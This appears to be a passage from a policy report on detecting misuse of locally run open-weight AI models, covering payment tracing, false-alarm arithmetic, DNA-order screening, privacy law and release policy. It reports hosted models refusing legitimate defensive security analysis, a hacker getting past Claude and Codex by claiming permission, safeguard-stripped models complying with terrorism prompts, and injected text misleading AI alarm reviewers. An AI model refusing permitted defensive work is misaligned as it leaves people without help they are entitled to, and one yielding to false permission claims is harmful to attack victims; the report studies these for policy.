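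Rapid7, a security company, found sellers offering prompts meant to defeat safeguards, chatbots that pass requests to a commercial model, customised open-weight models, and stolen accounts or access keys for legitimate services. Many sell subscriptions through the messaging app Telegram. The cheapest memberships cost a few dozen dollars, FraudGPT launched at a few hundred dollars a month, and professional systems can cost thousands. Rapid7 warns that prices change quickly and that many products are short-lived, renamed or fraudulent.

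Rapid7 doesn't describe how buyers pay, but the Chainalysis evidence shows that at least some AI sellers on Telegram accept cryptocurrency. If investigators can learn a seller's address, perhaps through a test purchase, they can look for other customers who paid it and trace the money to wherever the seller converts it.

Suppose a seller has 500 subscribers who each pay $200 a month. No single payment would interest a bank, but the seller receives $100,000 a month and probably wants to spend it. If the seller runs an open-weight model on a rented eight-chip server, they also pay about $32,000 to $40,000 a month in rent. The seller therefore leaves a trail of both income and rent, while a person who runs a copy for private use leaves only a much smaller trail of rent.

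What investigators find by tracing payments depends on the product. If the seller repackages a hosted model, as ThreatDown found that most do, the AI company may have the prompts and can close the account. If the seller uses a stolen key, the AI company bills the victim of the theft, so only the buyer's payment can help identify the criminal. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes two new sellers of cheap access to commercial models who quickly attracted interest and endorsements. One of them offered brokered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Tracing is most valuable when the seller really does host an open-weight model, because no AI company has records that investigators could use instead.

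Following payments is still a mostly hypothetical way to detect misuse. Neither Rapid7 nor Sophos traces a payment to the operator of an unrestricted model. A payment also proves only that someone bought access. The product may not have worked, and the buyer may have been a researcher or a curious teenager.

Closing a marketplace has limited effect too. Huione, a Cambodian group, ran a platform where criminals bought tools and laundering services. Burns Koven says the platform effectively shut down after FinCEN cut the group off from the US financial system, but its sellers carried on elsewhere with little interruption. Investigators may achieve more by watching a marketplace's payments for a time than by closing it immediately, although victims remain exposed in the meantime.

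Some criminals can use free software, which leaves no payment to trace. Sophos saw a forum member promote a free security-testing program that runs on a local model, with no subscription or access key.

### Threats that leave almost no financial trace

Financial monitoring works best against people who want money. The table compares several kinds of misuse by someone who runs a local copy.

| Misuse | Spending beforehand | Money taken | Best financial lead |
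|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scam | Small | Often millions | Victims' payments |
| Ransomware | Small | Ransom | The address in the demand |
| Selling access to a model | Server rental | Subscriptions | The seller's income and server bill |
| Espionage | Small for a government | None | Almost none |
| Violence by a self-funded individual | Often small | None | Almost none beforehand |
| Sexual images of children made and kept at home | A computer | None | Almost none |

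A person who plans an attack alone, pays for it from wages and wants no profit may never make a payment that looks unusual. A small model can run on a laptop, which the person probably already owns. If the plan requires rented chips or laboratory supplies, the payments may resemble those of a small business or a student. A bank that reported every such payment would mostly report innocent customers.

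Attackers who receive money from others are in principle easier to find, because someone has to send it. But FATF found that 69 percent of the jurisdictions assessed had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people for terrorist financing. The FBI's terrorism investigations were also linked to bank reports much less often than its financial crime investigations were.

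Ordinary bank records can still help after another source has identified a suspect. If a card statement lists a cloud company or a DNA supplier, police can ask that business for more detailed records. Those records might show when the suspect rented a server or which DNA sequence they ordered, even if neither payment was large or unusual enough for the bank to report.

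## Combining signals and handling false alarms

A cloud company, a DNA supplier and a bank may each hold a record that looks harmless on its own. Combining the records could expose a dangerous project. It could also put thousands of innocent people under suspicion, because dangerous customers are so rare that even an accurate check mostly flags harmless ones.

### Why one weak signal is nearly useless

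Suppose a check covers 10 million customers, 10 of whom are planning something dangerous. The base rate, or the share of harmful cases among all those checked, is one in a million. If the check has a sensitivity of 90 percent, it flags 9 of the 10. If its false positive rate is 1 percent, it also flags about 100,000 innocent customers.

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged customer is dangerous:

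chance = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With these figures, the chance that a flagged customer is involved in misuse is about 0.00009, or 1 in 11,000. The flag makes misuse 90 times more likely, but the initial probability is so low that the suspicion is still almost certainly wrong. At half an hour per alarm, checking them all would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 full-time staff for a year.

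A more sensitive check would barely help, since it could find only one more dangerous customer. Reducing false positives helps far more, and one way to do that is to require a second signal. Each independent signal multiplies the odds that a customer is dangerous by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which here is 0.9 ÷ 0.01, or 90.

| Independent signals required | Dangerous customers flagged | Innocent customers flagged | Chance that a flagged customer is dangerous |
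|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 100,000 | 0.009% |
| 2 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 42% |

The stricter rule has a price. Requiring three signals misses about three of the ten dangerous customers, while a single signal misses one.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measures the same problem in software that looks for AI agents an attacker has taken over. One detector ranked a random attack above a random harmless case about 88 percent of the time. But when 2 percent of cases were attacks, a setting meant to catch 80 percent of them produced about 12 false alerts for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1 percent, which is still a thousand times the rate of dangerous customers in the example above, there would be roughly 250 false alerts per true alert.

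### When signals overlap

Three signals work this well only if they are independent, meaning an innocent customer flagged by one check is no more likely than anyone else to be flagged by another. Real signals often share an innocent cause. A new biotechnology company might rent servers, order unusual DNA and make large payments from a recently opened account, all in the same month for one legitimate project.

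The next table keeps the sensitivity of each check at 90 percent and changes only the overlap between false alarms.

| Share of flagged innocents whom the next check also flags | Innocents left after two signals | After three | Chance that someone with all three is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1,000 | 10 | 42% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 250 | 3% |
| 20% | 20,000 | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 25,000 | 0.03% |

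With an overlap of 20 percent, each extra signal multiplies the odds by 4.5 instead of 90. Anyone planning to rely on a combined alarm should first measure how often the checks flag the same harmless people.

Adding more kinds of data can increase false alarms if the system flags people for any combination of matches. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that watches 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching. The chance of an innocent person matching 15 particular indicators is about 3 in 10^35. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, it will flag about 226 innocent people in a city of a million, because the average person matches five by chance.

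Pollanen's conclusion that changing the threshold can't prevent failure beyond a certain scale seems too strong for a system of fixed size. By the same formula, raising the threshold from 15 matches to 20 would reduce the expected number of false alerts to less than one, though the system would also miss dangerous people with 15 to 19 matches. The warning applies better to systems that keep adding data without raising the threshold. In another of Pollanen's examples, a system starts with 100 indicators, each with a 1 percent chance of a match, flags anyone with at least five matches, and collects 50 percent more data each year. It would flag about 3,700 innocent people per million at the start and more than half of everyone after four years.

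Giving each signal its own weight works better than counting matches. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tests software that learns the normal behaviour of each person, device and program on a simulated network. The behavioural alarms went off far too often when used alone. They became precise when the system gave rare events more weight, added up the evidence for each identity, and let suspicion about one identity affect the scores of those linked to it. A single organisation can do this because it knows which accounts and machines belong to whom, but a cloud company and a DNA supplier can't easily tell whether two customers with different names are the same person.

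Requiring two signals also works only if the threat produces two. If only 4 of the 10 dangerous customers deal with two of the companies that run checks, a two-signal rule catches about 3 of those 4 and none of the other 6. Acting on any single signal could catch most of the other 6 but would bring back the 100,000 false alarms. The problem is probably common, because people who work alone have fewer suppliers and accomplices. The European Commission's counter-terrorism agenda, *ProtectEU* (2026), attributes most recent attacks in the EU to lone actors and small cells.

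### Which threats show at which chokepoints

The table shows when a signal might arrive for each threat, and who would hold it, if the wrongdoer uses a local copy of a model.

| Threat | Computing power | DNA orders | Network traffic | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber intrusion | Before the attack; cloud company | None | During the attack; the victim | Afterwards, if there is a ransom or sale; bank or cryptocurrency exchange |
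| Biological attack | During planning, if at all; cloud company | Before the agent exists; DNA supplier | Almost none | During preparation; bank or card company |
| Fraud | Before the fraud, if at all; cloud company | None | As messages reach victims; email, phone and social media companies | As victims pay; banks and exchanges |
| Abuse imagery | Usually none, because a home computer is enough | None | When someone shares an image; online platforms | Only if someone sells images; payment company |

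None of these threats reliably produces three strong signals. The computing signal is weak for all of them because renting one server is ordinary. A biological attack has one strong signal, the DNA order, and an attacker who obtains a live pathogen avoids even that. An intrusion for profit has two, the network records and the payment, but the payment arrives after the damage, so combining them is more useful for catching the attacker than for preventing the attack.

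Fraud is the best candidate for combining signals. Phone and social media companies can detect a scammer contacting a victim shortly before a bank can detect the payment, and fraud is much more common than terrorism. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, a single check with the same accuracy as before would be right about one in 12 times it flagged a payment, instead of one in 11,000. The bank would then phone about 12 customers for each theft it stopped, which it can afford to do.

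### A hypothetical case, from first signal to intervention

In this hypothetical case, a man plans a biological attack with a model on his own computer, so no AI or cloud company has any record of it. He then orders DNA from a supplier that screens its orders.

The percentages below are all guesses. The ones for innocent customers apply only to those who have already set off the earlier alarms, to account for overlap between the signals.

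| What the supplier or police learn | Share of dangerous customers | Share of innocent customers | Chance that he is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| His order matches a sequence of concern | 90% | 1% | 1 in 11,000 |
| The employer he named has no laboratory | 60% | 2% | 1 in 370 |
| He can't explain what the DNA is for | 80% | 4% | 1 in 20 |
| Another supplier has reported him for a related order | 50% | 0.5% | 84% |

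The supplier's software pauses the order as soon as it finds the match. Odds of 1 in 11,000 justify a short delay but not a call to the police. A staff member looks up the customer's employer, then asks him about his project. When he can't answer, the supplier refuses the order and reports it.

Nineteen in 20 customers who reach this point are innocent, perhaps hobbyists or badly organised start-ups, so the report alone would not justify a search. But the police already have a report on this customer from another supplier, and the two together raise the chance that he is guilty to 84 percent. The police ask a court for access to the customer's bank and delivery records, which show purchases of laboratory equipment. A judge then approves a search, and officers find his conversations with the model on his computer.

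The supplier prevented the delivery on its own, but the police needed the other company's report to justify investigating the man. Neither supplier had to see the other's customer list, because both sent their reports to the same authority. If the man had first found a supplier that didn't screen, none of this would have happened.

### Who could join the records

Each industry already has some way of sharing warnings, mostly among its own members. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. This can help them recognise a method of misuse, but they have no customer records for copies run locally. American law protects banks from being sued for sharing suspicions of money laundering and terrorism with each other. DNA suppliers have the IGSC, though a clearinghouse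 for suspicious orders is still at an early stage. Network defenders have industry-specific information sharing and analysis centres, which circulate the internet addresses and malicious files used in attacks.

Sharing is easiest for defenders, partly because they can warn each other about a malicious file without naming anyone. Combining cloud, DNA and bank records would require exchanging the names of customers, nearly all of whom are innocent. None of these groups covers all four chokepoints, and three kinds of law make it hard to build one that does.

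Privacy law limits what a company can pass on and to whom. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for sharing personal data, restricts its use for new purposes, and puts special limits on handling data about criminal offences. In the US, the Stored Communications Act probably covers companies that rent out servers. It generally lets them give customer records, but not the content of communications, to another private company. It bars them from volunteering records or content to the government except in cases such as an emergency. An American cloud company may therefore find it easier to warn a competitor than to warn the police. This helps explain why a sponsor of the Cloud Security Act wants clearer rules for reporting.

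Competition law matters because many of the companies are rivals. If DNA suppliers exchanged customer lists, they might use them to win business, and a joint decision to refuse a customer could look like an illegal boycott. An independent body that receives the data and returns only warnings would reduce both risks.

A company that wrongly reports a customer may also worry about being sued. American law protects banks that file suspicious activity reports, but cloud companies and DNA suppliers have no protection as broad. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, including competition claims, over sharing technical signs of an attack, but it was never meant to cover DNA orders or bank accounts. Congress let it lapse in the autumn of 2025 and then renewed it for a short period, so it may no longer be in force.

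European police have somewhat clearer access to one of the four sources, financial information. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) reviews the operation of Directive 2019/1153, which sets rules for using this information to prevent and investigate certain crimes. The directive gives no similar access to records of chip rentals or DNA orders.

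### Explosives precursors as a working comparison

For more than a decade, the EU has asked ordinary businesses to report suspicious purchases of explosives precursors, which are chemicals that have everyday uses but can also go into homemade bombs. The current rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). Members of the public can't buy the most sensitive products at high concentrations unless their country issues licences. A business customer has to show identification, describe its trade and state the intended use. The seller must judge whether the use fits the trade and keep this information for 18 months.

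Sellers must also report suspicious transactions, including attempted ones, within 24 hours of deciding they are suspicious. Warning signs include a customer who can't plausibly explain the purchase, wants an unusual quantity or combination, refuses to show identification, or insists on an odd payment method. Each country has a contact point that takes reports at any hour. Online marketplaces must report too, but the European Union says this is not a general duty to monitor users, and a marketplace with reasonable procedures isn't liable under the Regulation for a case it misses.

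Evidence on an earlier version of the rules, which applied from September 2014, is encouraging but limited. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2017) found that fewer precursors were on the market, that reports of suspicious transactions had increased, and that some incidents, which it didn't describe, suggested the rules had helped prevent attacks. The main difficulty was the large number of sellers, since many of the chemicals are in household products.

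The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2018) reports that attacks with homemade explosives killed at least 195 people between November 2015 and May 2017, and that some terrorists had bought restricted chemicals by pretending to be professional users. The rise in attacks doesn't show that the rules failed, because the terrorist threat was growing for other reasons. But the Commission rarely had figures for suspicious transactions, and only 24 of the 273 businesses it surveyed online replied. Its favourable conclusions rest largely on the opinions of officials and industry, from which nobody can calculate a false positive rate or a sensitivity.

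The 2019 rules corrected one clear weakness by defining a professional user and requiring sellers to ask for evidence. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025) promised a 2026 proposal to revise the rules. *ProtectEU* confirmed in February that a review was under way and said that a forthcoming action plan would explore how to address misuse of DNA synthesis.

This approach suits DNA better than computing power. Far fewer companies sell gene-length DNA than household chemicals, and a DNA sequence, unlike an order for one server, gives a reviewer something specific to ask about. National contact points like those in the EU would be useful for both, because they let an authority connect reports from sellers that don't know about each other.

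The people consulted in 2018 generally considered a package of further controls along the supply chain disproportionate. Many of those consulted would have had to pay for the controls, but governments' own contact points also thought the package too radical and costly.

### Privacy objections and replies

Supporters of broad monitoring can argue that it costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. In the study of DNA suppliers that IFP cites, a human check cost about $14 per customer. At that rate, reviewing 100,000 people would cost $1.4 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of a pandemic. Supporters can add that companies already hold most of these records, and that AI developers routinely monitor hosted models without much public objection. In their view, combining the records would only replace oversight that society lost when developers published the weights.

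The comparison with hosted models is weaker than it looks, because someone who uses ChatGPT deals with one company and can choose another, while joined records of a person's payments, purchases and internet use would cover most of their life, whether or not they had ever used AI. The $14 also covers only the review, not the harm to an innocent person who loses a bank account or a research order. That person may never learn why, since American banks must keep their suspicious activity reports secret.

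False alarms also affect some groups more than others. Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 people under a rule that flags anyone who matches at least 3 of 100 indicators. In the first, residents have a 0.5 percent chance of matching each indicator, and the expected number of false alerts is about 1,400. In the second, which the authorities watch more closely, the chance is 2 percent and the expected number is about 32,300. That chance is four times as high, but it produces 23 times as many false alerts, and innocent residents can do little about it. Foreign researchers or users of privacy tools could also be flagged more often if the system treated their ordinary habits as warning signs.

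A government might also use the joined records for other purposes, such as finding a journalist's sources. Promises to limit how the records are used work only if future governments keep them.

These objections are strongest against a central database, and narrower designs avoid much of the problem. One is private matching, which lets two companies find the customers they have both flagged without revealing the rest. Each company converts a customer's identifier into a large number, h, and raises it to a secret power, using a form of arithmetic that nobody can practically reverse. They exchange the results, and each applies its own secret power to the other's numbers. The order makes no difference:

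(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a

The same customer therefore produces the same final number on both lists. If each company had independently flagged 100,000 innocent people, the companies would learn about 1,000 names that appear on both lists, and the other 99,000 on each list would stay private. But those 1,000 would still be false alarms. Matching also fails when a customer uses different names with the two companies, as a careful criminal would.

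Matching files is simpler than matching people. Europol is to develop a database of digital signatures, or hashes, of terrorist and extremist material, according to *ProtectEU*. Platforms can use such a database to recognise a known file without anyone sending them a copy. The same approach works for known abuse images, but a new image made with a locally run model has no signature on file until someone finds it.

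Another design leaves the records where they are until a court approves a search for a named person or a specific incident. Since the 1970s, American courts have given people little constitutional protection for records held by their banks, so Congress would have to require court approval by law. The main drawback is that investigators could not search the combined data for unknown suspects. That loss may be modest, because bank reports help more with investigating known suspects than with finding unknown ones.

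Roehner and colleagues accept similar limits for their proposal to screen laboratory purchases for suspicious combinations. They say the screening should follow US consumer-protection guidance and privacy law, and that sellers should tell customers about it. Telling customers may also warn a wrongdoer, but the EU publishes its warning signs for explosives precursors and still receives reports.

The security case is strong for checks on a short list of dangerous items, where most customers never set off an alarm and a person reviews each alarm. It is much weaker for combining everyone's records to look for patterns. The example with overlapping signals suggests that such a system could intrude on millions of people and still leave investigators with thousands of false leads.

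### Whether AI could sort the alarms

Stronger AI systems could make a long list of alarms easier to manage. A model can read the records attached to each alarm, look up a company, compare the order with the customer's earlier work and write a summary for a human reviewer. In the DNA study, AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate as human ones, and at the study's prices, 100,000 AI-assisted reviews would cost $118,000 instead of $1.4 million.

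Models with the same overall score can differ greatly in how many false alarms they raise. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested how well language models could find employees who were stealing or leaking information in a simulated company. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both scored 0.80 on F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of flags that are correct. But on ordinary activity, DeepSeek's false positive rate was 2.1 percent and Llama's was 81.3 percent. DeepSeek referred three people for investigation and Llama referred 41.

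If those rates held for the 100,000 false alarms in the first example, DeepSeek would leave 2,100 for people to review and Llama 81,300. Both would probably leave more, because people who have already set off an alarm look more suspicious than average and are harder to sort. The detector of hijacked agents described earlier flagged 11.8 percent of ordinary harmless cases but 38.7 percent of harmless cases chosen to be difficult. If DeepSeek's rate rose by the same factor, it would leave about 6,900.

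Both models in that comparison are well behind the best available in December 2026, so current systems may do considerably better. It is hard to tell from tests like these how much better, because wrongdoing is far more common in them than in real life. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) handles this sensibly by assuming that an organisation can review only a fixed number of false alarms. Its monitors score activity for suspicion from 1 to 10, and the best monitor is the one that catches the most misuse within that limit. A bank or DNA supplier could choose a system by deciding how many alarms its staff can examine properly and then comparing how much misuse each system catches within that limit.

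A better model also can't supply information that is missing from the record. If a bank knows only that a customer paid a cloud company $1,200, even a very capable model can't determine what he used the server for. AI should help most where the record is detailed, as with a DNA sequence, an attacker's session logs or a long customer history. To sort the vaguer alarms, it would need more data about the people flagged, which brings back the privacy problem.

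Using AI to review alarms also creates new risks. An attacker could put text in an order or a file to mislead the model that reads it. If several companies used the same model, they might all miss the same case or flag the same innocent customer, so their alarms would no longer be independent. European law generally gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that seriously affect them. A sensible division of work would let AI close the plainly harmless alarms, have staff recheck a random sample of them, and leave any decision to refuse or report a customer to a person.

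## Deciding how far to rely on detection

Detecting misuse is one of three ways to reduce harm from local copies of models. Governments and developers can also limit which models people can download, or better protect likely targets. These approaches can work together, but download limits have to be set before a model is released. A developer who publishes a model's weights and relies on others to detect misuse can't withdraw the model if detection turns out to be poor.

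### The case for limiting releases

In 2023, before the current models existed, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* proposed that developers should by default keep a model's weights private if its threats were significant and outweighed the benefits of release. Its examples of such threats included help with biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. The paper allowed for later release, since society might become better at defending itself in the meantime.

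Casper and colleagues stress that publishing a model is irreversible and that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so developers can at best make that training laborious. They want developers to test what a hostile user could turn a model into before publishing it. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, called such models wonderful, terrible and inevitable, and Casper and colleagues also value open models for helping researchers and spreading power more widely.

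Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, has measured how readily models help with terrorism. For the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, in July 2026, it listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, on 26 of those misuses. Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up and no jailbreak. Some prompts stated a harmful purpose, some gave no purpose, and some presented the user as a researcher. The testers graded nearly 2,500 answers on whether the model complied and whether it gave more help than ordinary public sources would.

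| Pilot result | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Refused outright | 57% |
| Warned of the danger, then answered anyway | 15% |
| Gave meaningful help beyond public sources | About a third |
| Complied when the prompt stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Complied when the user claimed to be a researcher | 42% |
| Complied, from two models stripped of their safeguards | 89% and 100% |

A larger round of tests followed in October. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five of more than 130 models failed. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. This strict standard is probably right for the subject, but a model could fail it after refusing nearly everything.

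The benchmark supports limiting open-weight models less strongly than it first seems to. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's closed model Claude did best in the pilot, so openness didn't determine how well a model's original safeguards worked. The results for models with their refusals removed are more relevant, because only open weights let a user make that change and keep the modified model. There were only two such models, and removing refusals can make a model less competent, but they complied almost every time, as one would expect.

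Tech Against Terrorism doesn't oppose open models, but it wants developers to try to remove their own safeguards before release and publish the results. It thinks a controlled release, or no release, may be appropriate if the safeguards are easy to remove and the model is very capable. OpenAI ran a similar test before releasing gpt-oss. Its researchers trained the model for biological and hacking misuse, and judged that it added little to what other open-weight models could already do.

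### The case for open release

Supporters of open release argue that defenders need models they control. Their best example is Hugging Face's response to the break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026. Uren (2026) explains in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, which meant sending them real attack commands and malicious code. The models' safeguards blocked these requests because the developers couldn't tell whether they were helping a victim or an attacker.

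Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. AI agents using the model read the complete log of the attack, reconstructed the order of events, worked out which passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company said this took hours instead of the usual days. It also didn't have to send sensitive data to anyone.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and co-founder of Coursera, describes a similar experience in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. His team asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for security flaws in OpenWorker, an open-source agent the team had written. Both refused to complete the review, so the team used GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Ng sees no security benefit in such refusals, because owners are better off finding a flaw before an attacker does.

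Others value open models because they give people more independence. *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that only open weights make an AI truly the user's property, and that this could matter a great deal if AI becomes central to the economy. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders can check a developer's claims about an open-weight model, and that communities in poorer regions can adapt one to languages that commercial developers neglect.

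Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and Ng was promoting an open-source product, so both had reasons to publicise these incidents. The refusals were still a problem, and in Hugging Face's case they came at a very bad time. Developers could reduce the problem by giving trusted defenders less restricted access to hosted models. Uren notes that Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak projects already do this for leading security firms and researchers. However, a company under attack benefits only if it already has approval, and it still has to send its data to someone else.

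The two incidents are a strong argument for keeping existing open-weight models available to defenders, but a weaker one for publishing every stronger model immediately. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were good enough for the work, and a stronger release would also help attackers.

### Making targets harder to harm

If governments can't keep capable models from attackers, they can only prepare for them. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026) agreed in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* and called the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors an unwinnable battle. He wants governments to assume that anyone will be able to run a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos on a desktop computer, and to concentrate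 on securing public and private systems.

Uren cites a hacker in Addis Ababa whose session logs OALABS recovered. The hacker told Claude and Codex that he had permission to attack his targets, and they rarely objected. Uren concludes that nobody can tell criminal hacking from legitimate testing without knowing the user's intent, so stricter refusals would hinder defenders as well as criminals. Defenders have another reason to hurry if, as Joshua Saxe argues, local copies have freed attackers from the risk of logging.

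Hardening works whichever AI model an attacker uses, and even if they use none. For example, browser makers could deliver security fixes sooner, which would leave less time for attacks like those GLM-5.3 produced against Firefox. Banks could delay unusual payments for a day. Neither measure requires anyone to watch what people do with AI.

But Uren admits that securing so many systems will be hard. A hospital may depend on equipment that its manufacturer no longer updates, and a new pathogen could spread for months before a vaccine is ready. Hardening also doesn't stop someone from making abuse images and keeping them at home.

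Uren's claim that limits can't work also looked less certain a month later. In July he reported that American officials were threatening sanctions against Chinese AI companies, while Beijing was considering export controls on open-weight models. He expected the frequent release of very capable models to end. The releases hadn't ended five weeks after that forecast, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. But two governments that want restrictions could probably slow future releases considerably.

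### Setting lower thresholds and releasing in stages

Tse and colleagues, of Concordia AI and Z.ai, propose a middle course in which an open-weight model would count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. A hosted model's developer can tolerate more dangerous abilities because filters and account bans reduce the risk, but an open-weight model has no such protection. They would also judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could make it do through further training, rather than by how it behaves when released.

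Their threshold depends on four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how much harm society can absorb. The last of these means that better defences can make a release acceptable. If every DNA supplier screened its orders, for instance, a model with some knowledge of biology would be less dangerous than it is now. The framework then sorts models into three zones:

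| Zone | Risk | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after hostile modification | Publish the weights, with basic safety practices |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra measures | Release in stages, or only to approved users |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone release |

The framework gives no formula for combining the four, so two developers could place the same model in different zones. This matters because *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. Like the framework, that paper proposes tying openness to a model's assessed risk.

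Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 two weeks after announcing the model, once vetted security partners had tested it in controlled settings and its safety evaluations were complete. Tse and colleagues present this as a good example of staged release, but they don't say what the partners found or whether Z.ai changed the model as a result.

GLM-5.3's safeguards barely hindered Irregular's and Anthropic's testers, so the two-week delay probably did little to make the published model refuse attackers. The delay may have helped more by giving partners time to find and fix flaws in their own software, though nobody has published a count of such fixes. A browser maker might be able to issue a fix within two weeks, but many hospitals and small firms would take longer to install it.

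The delay was also short compared with the four to seven months by which AISI found open-weight models trailing private ones. It lengthened a four-month gap by about 12 percent and a seven-month gap by about 7 percent. Staging is most useful as a safeguard if the developer would cancel the release after a bad result. If the developer has already decided to publish in two weeks, staging provides only a warning period.

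### Filtering the training data

Filtering hazardous material out of the training data is the most durable of the safeguards described earlier, and it makes a model less dangerous before it reaches any of these stages. Casper said in 2025 that current techniques withstand only a few dozen steps of hostile training, or a couple of hundred at best. A step is one round of adjustments to the weights.

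That low figure probably describes defences that developers add after the main training. In experiments published the same year, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers at AISI, found that filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the computing involved was roughly:

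6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations

At the rate assumed earlier for a rented H200, this would take about nine hours and cost $47 to $59. Resisting that much training is a large improvement on other methods, but computing costs alone wouldn't deter a determined group. Finding enough suitable text and knowing how to use it are probably greater obstacles.

Casper and colleagues report that O'Brien's filtering method used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science, and less well on niche topics or on attitudes such as a willingness to refuse. Developers may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long and expensive training run. Tse and colleagues point out that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that the user supplies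 or that it finds through a search tool.

Filtering helps most with biology, where DNA screening already offers a chance to catch misusers before they do harm, and least with hacking, where warning comes late and developers can't easily separate attack skills from defensive ones. A government that relied on both filtering and purchase checks would still have little protection against hackers.

### Three assumptions behind the disagreement

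People who agree that a model might be dangerous can still disagree about publishing it. Suppose that a developer can publish now or wait for a period that would reveal whether the model is dangerous. Waiting is worthwhile if:

p × (1 − q) × (1 − d) × H > B

Here p is the chance that the model would enable a serious harm, q is the chance that another developer publishes an equally capable model anyway, and d is the chance that detection stops the harm in time. H is the size of the harm beyond what attackers could have done without the model, and B is the benefit lost by waiting. If p is 5 percent, the table shows how large H must be, as a multiple of B, to justify waiting.

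| Chance that another developer publishes anyway | Detection never stops the harm | Detection stops it half the time | Detection stops it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| 50% | 40 | 80 | 200 |
| 80% | 100 | 200 | 500 |

Nobody knows the true values, but the formula shows why the disputes over extra harm, other developers and early warning matter so much.

Some sceptics think AI adds little to the harm from terrorism. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many predicted threats remain hypothetical and that terrorists prefer cheap, reliable tools to sophisticated ones. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". These are reasonable readings of history, but small models without safeguards are now also cheap and easy to use, so terrorists who prefer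 simple tools may still use them.

Open release may also add less risk than it appears to, because would-be attackers can already get some help from hosted models. Juelich (2026) reports in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all gave investigators from the US Government Accountability Office viable plans for terrorist attacks. Former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, also told her that they had begun using AI years earlier. But the developers of hosted models can read the investigators' prompts, fix the weakness and look for other users who exploited it, so a comparison with open models should allow for improvements in hosted models' safeguards.

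Comparing each new model only with the previous one can also be misleading. If every release adds 5 percent to the existing risk, each increase may look acceptable, but ten releases raise the risk by about 63 percent (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). For this reason, Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing the cumulative trend.

Recent releases support the view that one developer's restraint would achieve little. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, about six weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2 private for a year, attackers would still have had a highly capable alternative within weeks. A limit that covered every leading developer would achieve more. Few companies can train such models, and most of the strongest open-weight ones come from China, so the Chinese government's decision could matter more than any single company's.

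How useful detection is for early warning depends on the threat. DNA screening can give warning before a pathogen exists, but hacking gives little warning before it starts, and monitoring purchases more closely would seriously intrude on privacy. Detection is therefore a poor reason to publish a model whose main danger is hacking. Developers have to justify releasing such a model by its benefits to defenders, the readiness of targets, or the likelihood that others will publish something similar.

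### Testing the views against a future attack

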